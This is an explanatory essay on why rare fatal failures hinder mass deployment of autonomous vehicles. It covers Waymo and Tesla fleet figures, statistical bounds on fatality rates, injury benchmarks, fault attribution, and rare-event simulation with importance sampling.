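# Rare Fatal Failures as a Barrier to the Mass Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles and Robots

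## What are rare fatal failures, and where do driverless fleets stand?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or lorry that computers drive with no human at the controls. Companies in the United States and China already run such cars as taxis on public roads, and they usually drive well. A rare fatal failure is a mistake by an autonomous machine that kills someone and happens so seldom that millions of miles of good driving may not reveal it. Robots in warehouses, hospitals and homes can fail in the same way, though cars have by far the longest record.

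In a hypothetical case, a driverless car is following a van down a city street at dusk, at 30 miles an hour. A rolled-up carpet slides off the van's roof. A man steps off the pavement to drag it clear and crouches over it, so the car's cameras and laser scanner detect the man and the carpet as one long, low shape. The car's software has processed plenty of debris and many thousands of pedestrians, but nearly all of the pedestrians were upright. If it classifies the shape as debris that the car can drive over, the car will kill the man. Another car in the fleet might drive ten million miles without encountering anything like this.

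### The machine and its failures

Engineers call a machine in the physical world that computation controls a cyber-physical system. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, write the working of one as a loop of three equations:

$$\dot{\xi} = f(\xi, u, env), \qquad u = g(z), \qquad z = h(\xi, env)$$

Here $\xi$ is the state of the car (its position, heading, steering angle and speed) and $env$ is everything around it. The function $h$ represents the sensors, which turn the car's surroundings into a reading $z$. The controller $g$ turns that reading into a command $u$, and $f$ is the physics that turns the command into motion. Once the car has moved, the sensors produce a slightly different reading, and the loop repeats.

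Most of the difficulty is in $g$. In a modern system the controller is usually a neural network. Engineers call it a black-box controller because they can see which command it gives for any reading they feed it, but cannot tell from its internals what it would do with an untried reading. It has no line of code about men crouching over carpets that anyone could check. According to Elimelech and colleagues, engineers can often only tune such systems by trial, and so cannot fully guarantee their behaviour before deployment.

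A specification states what counts as doing the task properly, and a failure is any run that violates it. The test system in the same paper is a simulated car on a track with round obstacles. Its specification is to reach the end of the track without a collision, and a function called "status" returns 1 if a run meets it and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write such a precise specification for driving on a real street. A car that stops for the carpet and blocks an ambulance has arguably failed, even though it hit nothing. Deaths are easier to classify, since hardly anyone disputes that a car should not run over a pedestrian, even when people disagree about who was at fault.

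An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which it is designed to drive itself. A taxi's domain might be a few hundred square kilometres of one city, on streets that the company has mapped, and never in snow. Narrowing the domain is an easy and effective safety measure because it removes entire types of situations at once. It doesn't remove hazards that can occur anywhere, such as a carpet falling off a van.

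### How often human drivers kill

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven, or one death in about 91 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 7,600 years to drive that far.

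A newer NHTSA press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 10, 2026), gives 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026. The comparable rate is the 1.05 for the same months of 2025, not the full-year 1.10, because the second half of the year tends to be deadlier. The rate was 1.15 in each of the last two quarters of 2025.

These rates count deaths, including those of pedestrians and cyclists, and one crash can kill several people, so fatal crashes are a little rarer than the rates suggest. The rates are also averages over very different roads. In 2025 the estimated rate ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The standard that driverless cars have to match has also risen. The national rate was 1.38 in 2021, and human driving in America has become about a fifth less deadly in the four years since, with driverless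 cars contributing almost nothing to the change.

### Three ways for a failure to be rare

The word "rare" covers three different things, and arguments about driverless cars often go wrong because each side has a different one in mind.

Sometimes the situation itself is rare, such as a light aircraft landing on the road or a sinkhole opening in front of the car. The software has not encountered such events because they almost never happen. Engineers can prepare for one only if somebody thinks of it, and nobody can list every strange event that might occur.

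More often, probably, every element is familiar and only the combination is rare, as with the man with the carpet. Suppose that four ordinary conditions, such as low sun or debris in the lane, each occur independently in one mile out of 100. All four then coincide once in 100 million miles, which is about as often as American drivers kill someone. With 30 such conditions, however, there are 27,405 possible groups of four, and a car will encounter one of them about every 3,650 miles. Cars would therefore meet rare combinations routinely, even though each one is too rare to test on the road. Real conditions are not independent (rain brings both glare and umbrellas), so some combinations are much more common than this and others are rarer.

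The simulated car of Elimelech and colleagues is a simpler example of the same thing. Its environment contains only a curved track and circular obstacles, each defined by a position and a radius, and no obstacle is unusual on its own. The designers trained the car to avoid collisions wherever the obstacles lie, so when it crashes, the cause must be how the obstacles and the track are arranged.

A car can also fail, very rarely, in a common situation. A car that passes five intersections per mile and makes a fatal error at one in every 500 million would kill once per 100 million miles at intersections alone. That is close to the overall death rate for human drivers, yet the car's record at intersections would look spotless to any tester.

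This can happen even though a computer should give the same output whenever it receives the same input. In the model above, the paper assumes that the environment is the only source of variation, so a scene that causes a crash causes it every time. On a real street, however, no two approaches to an intersection give the sensors the same reading, because the sun has moved or a raindrop sits on a lens. One could therefore argue that the mishandled common situation is really a rare combination of details too small for a person to notice. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. More recorded driving helps a great deal with ordinary intersections, somewhat with odd combinations of familiar things, and hardly at all with the aircraft.

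### Who is driving?

Before counting miles or crashes, we need to know whether a human was responsible for the driving. With driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but a person in the driver's seat must watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. In driverless operation, nobody in the vehicle has that duty, and often nobody is in it at all. SAE International, the engineering body whose automation scale most of the industry uses, classifies this kind of driver assistance as level 2 and driverless operation under limited conditions as level 4.

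Product names blur the line between driver assistance and full self-driving. Tesla sells private owners a product called Full Self-Driving that they must supervise, and its Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, runs on an unsupervised version of the software with the same name, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has called the plan of improving driver assistance until it becomes full self-driving a "false summit", which Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, took as aimed at Tesla. Waymo is not neutral, since it competes with Tesla, but an assistance system could still seem closer to full self-driving than it is. A system that needs its driver to step in once every 10,000 miles gives its owner perhaps one scare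 a year and feels nearly finished. Without a driver, the same system would face about 9,000 such moments in the distance over which American drivers, on average, kill one person.

Crash counts also mix driver-assistance and driverless systems. NHTSA collects reports on both under its Standing General Order, but the reporting threshold is lower for driverless systems. Their operators must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, even slight property damage, according to Waymo's safety data page. In 41% of Waymo's own reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. A total of "self-driving crashes" can therefore include both a motorway death in a car with an inattentive owner at the wheel and a scratched bumper on an empty taxi. Mixing the two can just as easily make the technology look safer than it is, because human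 drivers correct the software's mistakes during assisted miles, which makes those miles weak evidence of what it would do alone.

The cleaner unit is the rider-only mile, a mile with no human driver or safety operator in the vehicle. (The name is a little misleading. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles there carry no passenger either. An empty car has no occupant to kill, which already makes its miles different from a human driver's.)

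### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. The table lists those miles alongside Bloomberg's estimates of fleet size and service area, which Herger (2026) cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* on September 1. The fleet and area figures are lower bounds because Waymo does not publish exact numbers.

| Area | Rider-only miles to June 2026 (millions) | Cars, at least | Service area, at least (km²) |
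|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 500 | 900 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 1,200 | 860 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 900 | 310 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 300 | 390 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 200 | 260 |

Smaller fleets, from a few dozen cars to about 200, served Miami, Nashville, Dallas and other cities. In September, Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* put Waymo's total at more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities. These cars drive around 50 million miles a quarter, or about 3.8 million a week, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 earlier in 2026. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, but that plan comes from the news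 site Semafor's unnamed sources, as cited in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026).

Tesla's fleet looks bigger or much smaller than Waymo's depending on what one counts. Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025 with Model Y cars, opened the Cybercab to the public in Austin in early September 2026, and added Dallas on November 19. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) gives the number on the state's register of automated vehicles by November 26, up 285 in a single day. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* also counted 734 Model Ys on the register a day earlier. Tesla therefore has more registered vehicles in Texas than Waymo, which had 1,321 in mid-November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

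But as Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises As Cybercabs Overtake Model Ys* points out, the register covers vehicles with permission to run, whether or not they carry anyone. Riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs. Miles are a better measure, and by miles Tesla is far behind Waymo. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Tesla's unsupervised driving at one million miles in September, a distance Waymo's fleet covers in about two days. Tesla's first safety report, cited by Teslarati, lists 608,130 miles without a safety monitor in Dallas by October 18 and more than that in Austin, so the total had passed 1.2 million by then.

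The size of other fleets is harder to determine. Amazon's Zoox opened rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, in a purpose-built vehicle without manual controls, and remains far smaller than Waymo. The figures for China are about a year old. Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless Apollo Go rides a week at the end of October 2025, and its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide each had roughly a thousand robotaxis around the end of that year.

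Driverless fleets are still far from mass deployment. The quarterly mileages in NHTSA's estimate add up to 3.32 trillion miles of American driving in 2025. At that rate, the country drives as many miles in 43 minutes as Waymo has ever driven rider-only. Waymo now drives 200 million miles a year, or about one in every 17,000 American miles. Even 20,000 cars, each driving as much as today's do (very roughly 50,000 miles a year), would cover only a billion miles a year, or 0.03% of the total.

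One per cent of American driving seems a modest threshold for "mass" deployment. It amounts to 33 billion miles a year, or some 660,000 cars driving about 50,000 miles each. Building that many is no longer far-fetched. Tesla has announced a building at its Berlin factory designed to produce up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029, Teslarati reported. All the cars in such a fleet would presumably run much the same software and share its flaws. A flaw that kills once in 100 million miles would kill someone every six months, on average, in a fleet with Waymo's present mileage, and almost every day in a fleet that did one per cent of American driving.

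## How many miles would show that fatal crashes are rarer than with human drivers?

Waymo's cars have driven about three times as far as Americans drive, on average, for each road death. That isn't far enough to settle whether they kill less often, because only about three deaths would be expected if humans drove the same distance. By luck alone, human drivers would have about a one in five chance of at most one death.

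### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose that a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and that each one is independent of the others. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Cut a drive of $n$ miles into $m$ short stretches, and the chance of a fatal crash in any one stretch is about $\lambda n/m$. The chance of getting through all of them is $(1-\lambda n/m)^m$, which approaches a simple limit as the stretches get shorter:

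$$P(\text{no fatal crash in } n \text{ miles}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

Now take a fleet that has driven $n$ miles without a fatal crash. How high could its true rate be before such a clean record became a surprising piece of luck? By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%. Setting $e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05$ gives $\lambda n = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

$$\lambda_{95} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

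To bring this bound down to 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet needs to drive $3.0/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a fatal crash.

$3/n$ is an upper limit on the true rate, not an estimate of it. A fleet that could never kill anyone would get the same bound as one that had been lucky over the same number of miles.

If the fleet has had $k$ fatal crashes, the same reasoning uses the chance of $k$ or fewer:

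$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} e^{-\lambda n}\frac{(\lambda n)^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

The 3.0 then becomes 4.7 for one fatal crash, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. A single fatal crash therefore increases the distance a fleet must cover by more than half.

### RAND's billions of miles

The figure of 275 million miles is best known from *Driving to Safety*, which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock wrote for the RAND Corporation in 2016. Their human benchmark was the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is almost the same as today's. They imagined a fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to drive 275 million.

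The second calculation finds how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. A Poisson count of $N$ deaths has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$, so the 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{N}$ of the count. A 20% margin therefore requires 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the imaginary fleet would need 400 years to drive.

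Kalra and Paddock's third calculation is closest to what the public wants to know. If driverless cars really had a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that their rate is lower by any amount. The distance is so long because the two rates are close together, and the difference between them has to be distinguished from random variation in the number of deaths.

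*Driving to Safety* concluded that nobody could prove a driverless car safe by test driving before putting it on sale. That still holds, although its assumed fleet of 100 cars is small by today's standards. Its figure of 11 billion miles applies to a car that is 20% better than human drivers, but people often quote it for any driverless car. With exact Poisson probabilities and the 2025 human rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the same test requires about 1.8 billion miles for a car that halves the death rate and about 570 million for one that cuts it by 80%. For a cut of 95%, about 272 million miles would be enough, since such a fleet would have an 86% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

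### Waymo's fatal crashes

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, about a million short of that last figure. Its cars have been in fatal crashes, though they seem not to have been at fault. If they had been in none, the upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, the same as the human rate to two decimal places.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes involving level 4 vehicles in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. The first fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a human driver hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, on September 14, 2025. By Waymo's account, reported in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025), a motorcyclist hit the back of an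 empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian during a right turn. Less than a second later, another car hit the motorcyclist, and its driver fled. Waymo's federal filing, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), lists the outcome as a fatality.

Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted three fatal collisions by late August 2026. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing him against an empty Waymo. This matches a death in Dallas on August 7, covered in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A total that stops in June and leaves out Dallas should not include this death.

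So the count for the 271.3 million miles is two, possibly more. Press counts can miss someone who dies in hospital weeks later, and at least one case from June is unclear. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) lists the severity of that crash, which involved a motorcycle, an SUV and a stationary Waymo in San Francisco, as unknown. The table shows how much each additional case would matter.

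| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.10 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 272 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 431 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 572 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 705 |

With two fatal crashes, Waymo's record is consistent with a death rate anywhere from 0.13 to about 2 times the human rate. Including the Dallas crash means also adding the miles driven since June. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), so it had reached at least 307 million by the end of August. With three fatal crashes over that distance, the upper bound is about 2.5 times the human rate.

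This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because the human rate counts deaths while the table counts Waymo cars involved in fatal crashes. When two human drivers collide and one dies, that is one death but two involved vehicles. According to Waymo, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, involving 3.3 vehicles. Fatal crashes involve fewer vehicles on average, since many are a single car leaving the road or hitting a pedestrian.

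If fatal crashes involve one and a half vehicles on average, human drivers are involved in about 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about four over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer a bit under a quarter of the time, so Waymo's count is only weak evidence that its vehicles have fewer fatal crashes. Waymo says that it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it publishes no separate figure for them.

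### What the injuries show

Injury rates are easier to compare because there are many more injuries than deaths. Waymo claims that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance (55 fewer). It also claims 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury (841 fewer) and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle (357 fewer). These are the company's own figures and cover all crashes, whoever was at fault.

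A 95% reduction that amounts to 55 fewer crashes implies that about 58 were expected and three were observed. The city rates are consistent with two of the three being in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. If the benchmark is treated as exact, a Poisson interval around three runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it is still uncertain whether 58 is the right number to expect.

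Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for the areas where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways. Human drivers crash more often in some parts of a city than in others, so Waymo weights the human crash rate $b_i$ in each area $i$ by the share $w_i$ of its own miles driven there. The benchmark is $\sum_i w_i b_i$.

Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre, and do 70% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3.2 crashes per million miles. For a taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre, the method correctly raises the benchmark to 5.2 to reflect the higher risk there. But it can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo does a larger or smaller share of its driving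 at night than human drivers do, the benchmark is off by an unknown amount.

Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo must report nearly all of its own. For crashes with any injury, Waymo assumes that 32% of human crashes go unreported to the police, so it raises the human rate from about 2.6 per million miles to the published benchmark of 3.77. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which is about 82% lower than the corrected human rate and about 74% lower than the uncorrected one. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

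Outside experts have checked parts of this. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, in a peer-reviewed study that compared crashes over 56.7 million rider-only miles with the same location-adjusted benchmarks. Of the 11 crash types, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction. The study is Waymo's own research, and its peer review doesn't cover the quarterly updates that have since raised the total to 271.3 million miles. Anyone can recompute the updated results from the files Waymo publishes, but the mileage in them comes from Waymo.

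Teoh and colleagues are more independent, since they work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. To get around the reporting problem, they read the crash reports themselves. They had 977 incidents after removing duplicates, and for each one they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. Only 22% of the crashes that qualified for the study seemed worth reporting to the police, even counting the "maybes".

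For Waymo's driverless cars in four cities, this left 64 crashes in almost 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive reported a rate of 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer crashes. Collision Repair Mag reported 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because Waymo drove only 555,000 miles there, and human drivers at the four-city average would have had only about two such crashes over that distance.

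Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, which differs from the IIHS study's figure for the city. The two figures measure different things, and the IIHS study stops in 2024. The study also compares Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This difference probably explains some of the gap, and it shows how much a result can depend on the benchmark. Both methods still find a clear overall improvement. The IIHS study is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and it also relies on Waymo's mileage.

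### From injuries to deaths

It is still an assumption that deaths have fallen by about as much as serious injuries, though Waymo offers a reason to expect an even larger fall. The main causes of fatal crashes include speeding, drunk driving, distraction and unbelted passengers, and the company designed its cars to avoid the driver's part in these or reduce the harm.

The few fatal crashes so far don't fit very well with the assumption that the 95% reduction carries over to them. If it did, we would expect Waymo to have been involved in about 0.2 fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, given the human rate of 1.5 assumed above. It has been involved in two, and the chance of two or more would be about 2%. By Waymo's definitions, both should be among its three crashes with a serious injury or worse, whereas among human drivers only about one in 14 such involvements would be fatal. Three crashes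 are far too few for a firm conclusion, though, and Waymo leaves out cases for which it hasn't yet obtained a police report.

Chance may be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that Waymo's design removes the mistakes of one driver, while the speeding and drunk drivers around its cars remain. Waymo's figures by type of crash are consistent with this. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 for human drivers. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end collisions, from 169 to 88. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 for human drivers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The improvement is therefore smallest in crashes where a Waymo can do least about the other driver. In both fatal crashes, somebody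 ran into the Waymo from behind.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), found a similar pattern across all operators that report to the federal government. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

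Jang's paper also estimates the effect of empty cars. About 28% of the more serious driverless crashes in the comparison injured somebody, against 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with a passenger on board, the share rose to 44%, so empty seats account for about 42% of the apparent difference. Fleets would lose this advantage if they kept their cars fuller. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This answers the objection well for how often its cars crash, but less well for deaths, since the number of people in a car affects how many of them can die.

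Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways and covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too little on freeways. It began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, paused in May 2026, resumed in July and stopped again in November after the state barred it, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The state objected to cars entering construction zones and failing to respond properly to a police vehicle. Waymo's record with intersections and cyclists in San Francisco is very little evidence of how its cars would handle roadworks at 65 miles an hour.

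The Poisson calculation also assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its driving software. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each release as a sudden change in the risk that an insurer covers. The paper estimates how much weight an insurer should give to a city's own crash record rather than the average of all the cities. Even with 648 crashes of all kinds, the weights were between 0.12 and 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two fatal crashes, divided by city and software version, would give an insurer almost no information.

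The changes may well improve safety. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, in which Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. If so, today's cars are safer than the long-run average suggests. But a new release could also introduce a fatal flaw that none of the earlier miles could have revealed. The strict solution would be to restart the count with each release, but that would make proof almost impossible, because at 4 million miles a week one version would have to stay on the road for 16 months to reach 275 million.

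Waymo answers that researchers routinely pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Its total is also weighted towards recent software, with over a third of the miles coming from the first half of 2026. Pooling seems reasonable for judging whether the programme as a whole has reduced injuries so far, but it doesn't help much in judging whether next month's release has a rare fatal flaw.

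### Should blameless crashes count?

All of the comparisons so far include crashes that the driverless car did nothing to cause. Many of Waymo's supporters object to this, and the fatal crashes show why. An empty car could probably have done nothing about somebody ramming the queue behind it. Many less serious crashes are similar. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, and found a striking number of serious mistakes by other drivers. Insurance claims, which depend on liability, also favour Waymo. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million miles, 92% fewer than for human drivers.

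Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for almost 30 years, wants to count every crash, regardless of fault. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he imagines a robotaxi that brakes so abruptly that human drivers keep running into it. The law blames the drivers behind, but if the car is in twice as many crashes as a human driver and twice as many people get hurt, nobody would call it safer. A company that counts only at-fault crashes also has less reason to teach its cars to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes.

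Koopman also objects to relying on blame because of who assigns it. Courts can take years to do so, and a company can settle a case without admitting any. In the meantime, the public mostly has the company's account. He mentions a robotaxi that turned left in front of a speeding car, injuring one person in each vehicle. Its operator described the other driver as mostly at fault. Jang's work on crash types provides some independent evidence that such accounts can mislead. It used a language model to determine from the operators' descriptions which vehicle had hit the other, with instructions to go by the contact alone. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless vehicle had hit the other, but the model's output matched in only seven.

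The braking argument looks weaker for Waymo than it did as a thought experiment. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. If Waymo's driving style provokes some of these collisions, something else about it prevents even more of them. The result covers one company up to 2024, so Koopman can still argue that a metric has to work for the whole industry, including companies whose cars drive less smoothly.

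Koopman proposes splitting each death equally among the vehicles involved, regardless of fault. This removes the mismatch between deaths and vehicles, because the shares add up to the actual number of deaths. The Tempe crash involved three vehicles and the San Francisco crash involved seven, so Waymo's total is $1/3 + 1/7$, or just under 0.5.

He read that number too harshly, calling it roughly comparable to a human figure of 0.63 to 0.7 at 100 million miles. But 63% is the probability of at least one fatal crash over that distance, while the expected number, at his assumed rate of one per 100 million miles, is one. A reader replied below the essay that even a perfect driver would be in about half as many fatal crashes as the average driver because of other people's mistakes, so Waymo looked closer to perfect than to average.

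Waymo has driven much further since then. If its total for the five areas still stood at 0.48 deaths at the end of June 2026, its rate was 0.18 deaths per 100 million miles, 84% below the national average. This is weak evidence because it rests on two crashes that happened to involve many vehicles, so only a fraction of each death was assigned to Waymo. If a Waymo killed one pedestrian in a crash involving no other vehicle, the full death would be assigned to Waymo and its rate would triple.

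Koopman would keep both measures, with total deaths per mile as the main one and at-fault crashes as a check on whether robotaxis are merely shifting blame to human drivers. An independent party would have to assign blame, and none does so routinely now.

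## Can simulation stand in for the missing miles?

Simulation is an appealing way to supply the miles that driverless fleets lack, because a simulated mile endangers nobody and takes only a little computing time. But if the simulation is realistic, fatal crashes are as rare in it as they are on the road, so it isn't enough to let a simulated car drive around and wait for one.

Suppose the simulated car crashes with probability $p$ in any one mile, and engineers estimate $p$ by counting the crashes over $n$ miles. The typical error of their estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is

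$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) starts from this formula. Reducing the error to 10% requires an $n$ of about $100/p$, the distance over which the car crashes about 100 times. At 1.9 crashes per million miles, a common estimate for human drivers, $n$ is about 53 million miles. At the rate of deaths in human driving, it is 9.1 billion miles, close to the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock calculated for road testing.

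Simulators can cover such distances, but slowly. O'Kelly and colleagues' simulator ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, a thousand processors, each simulating a car traveling at 30 miles an hour, would need about 14 months to cover 9.1 billion miles. Simulations ran about 15 times slower when the driving software worked from camera images. Engineers would also have to repeat the simulation for the next software release.

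### The curse of rarity

Rarity hinders training as well as testing. Each example a neural network trains on yields a small adjustment to the network's parameters, and the training program applies the average adjustment over a batch of examples. An uneventful mile contains almost no information about how to avoid killing someone, but it still yields a random adjustment, and these random adjustments cancel out only over a great many miles. A mass of ordinary data therefore obscures the few examples that matter, a problem Liu and Feng (2024) call the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

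They also put a number on it. Let $Y$ be the adjustment to one parameter from one example, and let $\rho$ be the fraction of examples that are safety-critical. If the uneventful examples cancel out on average, a programmer could set all of their adjustments to zero without changing the expected result. The noise, however, would be very different:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(Y \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{critical}})$$

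Here $\mathbb{1}_{\text{critical}}$ is 1 for a safety-critical example and 0 otherwise. If one example in a million is critical, including the uneventful ones makes the variance at least a million times larger, and the batch would have to be a million times bigger to offset that.

The inequality assumes that uneventful examples yield adjustments about as large as critical ones. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Once a network handles ordinary driving well, uneventful examples should yield smaller adjustments, so the factor of a million is probably too high for a mature system. But a safer car gets into fewer dangerous moments, so its engineers have fewer critical examples to train on. Standard methods for lopsided data aren't enough either, because according to Liu and Feng they usually work for ratios below a thousand to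 one, while the ratio in safety-critical perception for driving often exceeds a million to one.

The inequality points to discarding the uneventful data as a remedy, but somebody has to decide which moments are critical. In an earlier version of the argument, Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, warn against keeping only the crashes, because a network also needs the near misses in which the car avoided a crash. Even a recording that ends in a crash may show nothing dangerous until its last few seconds. The man crouching over the carpet would be hard to pick out automatically, since software that has classified him as debris has no basis for marking the moment as dangerous.

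### Raising the odds and correcting for it

Rare-event simulation avoids the wait for rare failures by generating dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then correcting the result for the difference. The usual method is importance sampling, which is easiest to follow with invented numbers.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in front of the car under test in one encounter out of 10,000. The car crashes in one out of 10 of these cut-ins and never crashes otherwise, so its crash rate is $0.0001 \times 0.1$, or one in 100,000 encounters. Engineers who don't know this and simulate ordinary traffic need about 10 million encounters to measure the rate to within 10%.

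Now they change the simulator so that half of all encounters are sharp cut-ins. In 2,000 encounters they get about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Taken at face value, that is one crash in 20 encounters, which is absurdly high. But the engineers know exactly how much they exaggerated the danger. A sharp cut-in has a probability of 0.0001 in real traffic and 0.5 in the simulator, so each crash counts as only $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$ of a crash. The estimate becomes

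$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{2000} = 0.00001$$

This is the right answer, again to within about 10%, from 2,000 encounters instead of 10 million.

The correction factor is called the likelihood ratio. In general, if $P(x)$ is the probability of a run $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the altered simulator, the estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}_{\text{crash}}(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

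The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ gives every run that could end in a crash a nonzero probability. How fast it converges depends on $q$. The best $q$ would simulate only crashes, in their true proportions. Every weight would then equal $p$, and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build that simulator without already knowing $p$, so practical methods all approximate it.

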